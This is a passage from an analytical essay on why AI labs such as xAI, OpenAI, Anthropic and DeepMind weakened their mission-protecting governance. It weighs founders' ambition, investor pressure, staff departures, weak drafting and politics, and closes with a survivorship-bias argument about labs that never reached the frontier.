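Founders' ambition best explains what happened at xAI, where Musk had the power to drop the company's benefit corporation status and no investor visibly gained from it. It also fits the extra votes that Anthropic's founders received when investors were competing for shares. It plausibly explains OpenAI's 2024 plan to end nonprofit control, which went beyond what investors had publicly demanded. The removal of OpenAI's profit caps fits the capital ratchet much better, since investors had pressed for it.

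An ambitious founder can also keep a lab independent. Murati had enough votes on the board of Thinking Machines to block a sale, and she turned down a $1 billion offer from Meta in 2025. Meta then reportedly began recruiting her staff aggressively. Her votes couldn't stop them from leaving, and five founding members eventually went to Meta.

Pressure from staff is harder to separate from the need for capital, because labs raise capital partly to pay their staff. But if the directors of a lab that can cover its own costs still back down when employees threaten to leave, investors' bargaining power is not the reason.

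Having a rich parent company doesn't stop a lab from losing staff either. In one week in June 2026, Google lost a co-leader of its Gemini models to OpenAI and John Jumper, co-inventor of the protein-folding system AlphaFold, to Anthropic. Engineers told Nolan that some colleagues wanted shares in rival labs before those labs went public, but the engineers also blamed aggressive recruiting and frustration at falling behind in coding. Investors who bid up one lab's shares can make it harder for another lab to keep its researchers, even if the second lab never raises money from those investors.

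In the cases here, though, staff departures have more often deprived labs of talent and bargaining power than changed a charter. The clearest case of employees overcoming a mission lock is still OpenAI in November 2023.

### Drafting and politics

xAI could easily drop its benefit status because the terms were weakly drafted. The status lasted only as long as the people it was supposed to restrain supported it, and xAI seems to have faced little consequence for the missing reports. DeepMind's ethics board had a similar flaw, since most of its members worked for the company whose use of AI they might have had to oppose.

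But a gap in a lab's governing documents doesn't explain why someone wanted to use it. To show that drafting was the main cause, we would need two labs under similar financial pressure, one with a well-written mission lock that held and one with a badly written lock that failed. OpenAI's 2023 crisis is evidence against drafting as the main cause, because the board had clear legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make his dismissal last.

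Political pressure has mostly helped the mission so far. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control after former employees and other charities petitioned the two attorneys general, even though Altman said, according to Fortune, that it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company."

A government that wanted faster progress or military uses could also weaken a lock by pressing a lab to drop its restrictions. A lab with large savings would be as exposed to this pressure as a poor one. None of the governance changes at these six labs fits that pattern.

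### The labs that nobody counts

All six labs either raised a great deal of money or found a rich owner. That makes them a poor sample for judging what happens when investors ask a lab to give up its mission protections, because a lab that refuses may never grow large enough to be noticed.

Suppose 20 labs start with a mission lock, and all of them need a large sum to reach the frontier. Ten find investors who accept the lock. The other ten meet investors who insist on removing it, and five of those labs agree while five refuse and stay small. Someone who studies only the 15 labs that reached the frontier will find that investors demanded removal at a third of them, and that every lab facing the demand agreed. Across all 20 labs, investors demanded removal at half, and half of the labs facing the demand refused.

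Studying only successful labs can therefore make investors' demands look rarer and harder to resist than they are. EleutherAI's decision to keep its charitable status is one of the few refusals on record. There may be many more, since neither a lab nor an investor has much reason to publicize a deal that didn't happen.

The missing labs also suggest that capital could weaken mission protections even if no lab conceded anything. If all ten labs in the example had refused, every charter would have stayed intact, but only ten locked labs instead of 20 would have reached the frontier. Companies with no mission lock might have taken the other places.

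This would be a filter rather than a ratchet, and a study of charter amendments would miss it. It also makes it less clear that refusal serves the mission. A small lab can keep its promises, publish useful research and criticize the leaders, but it can't decide when the most capable models come out. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pledge to pause.
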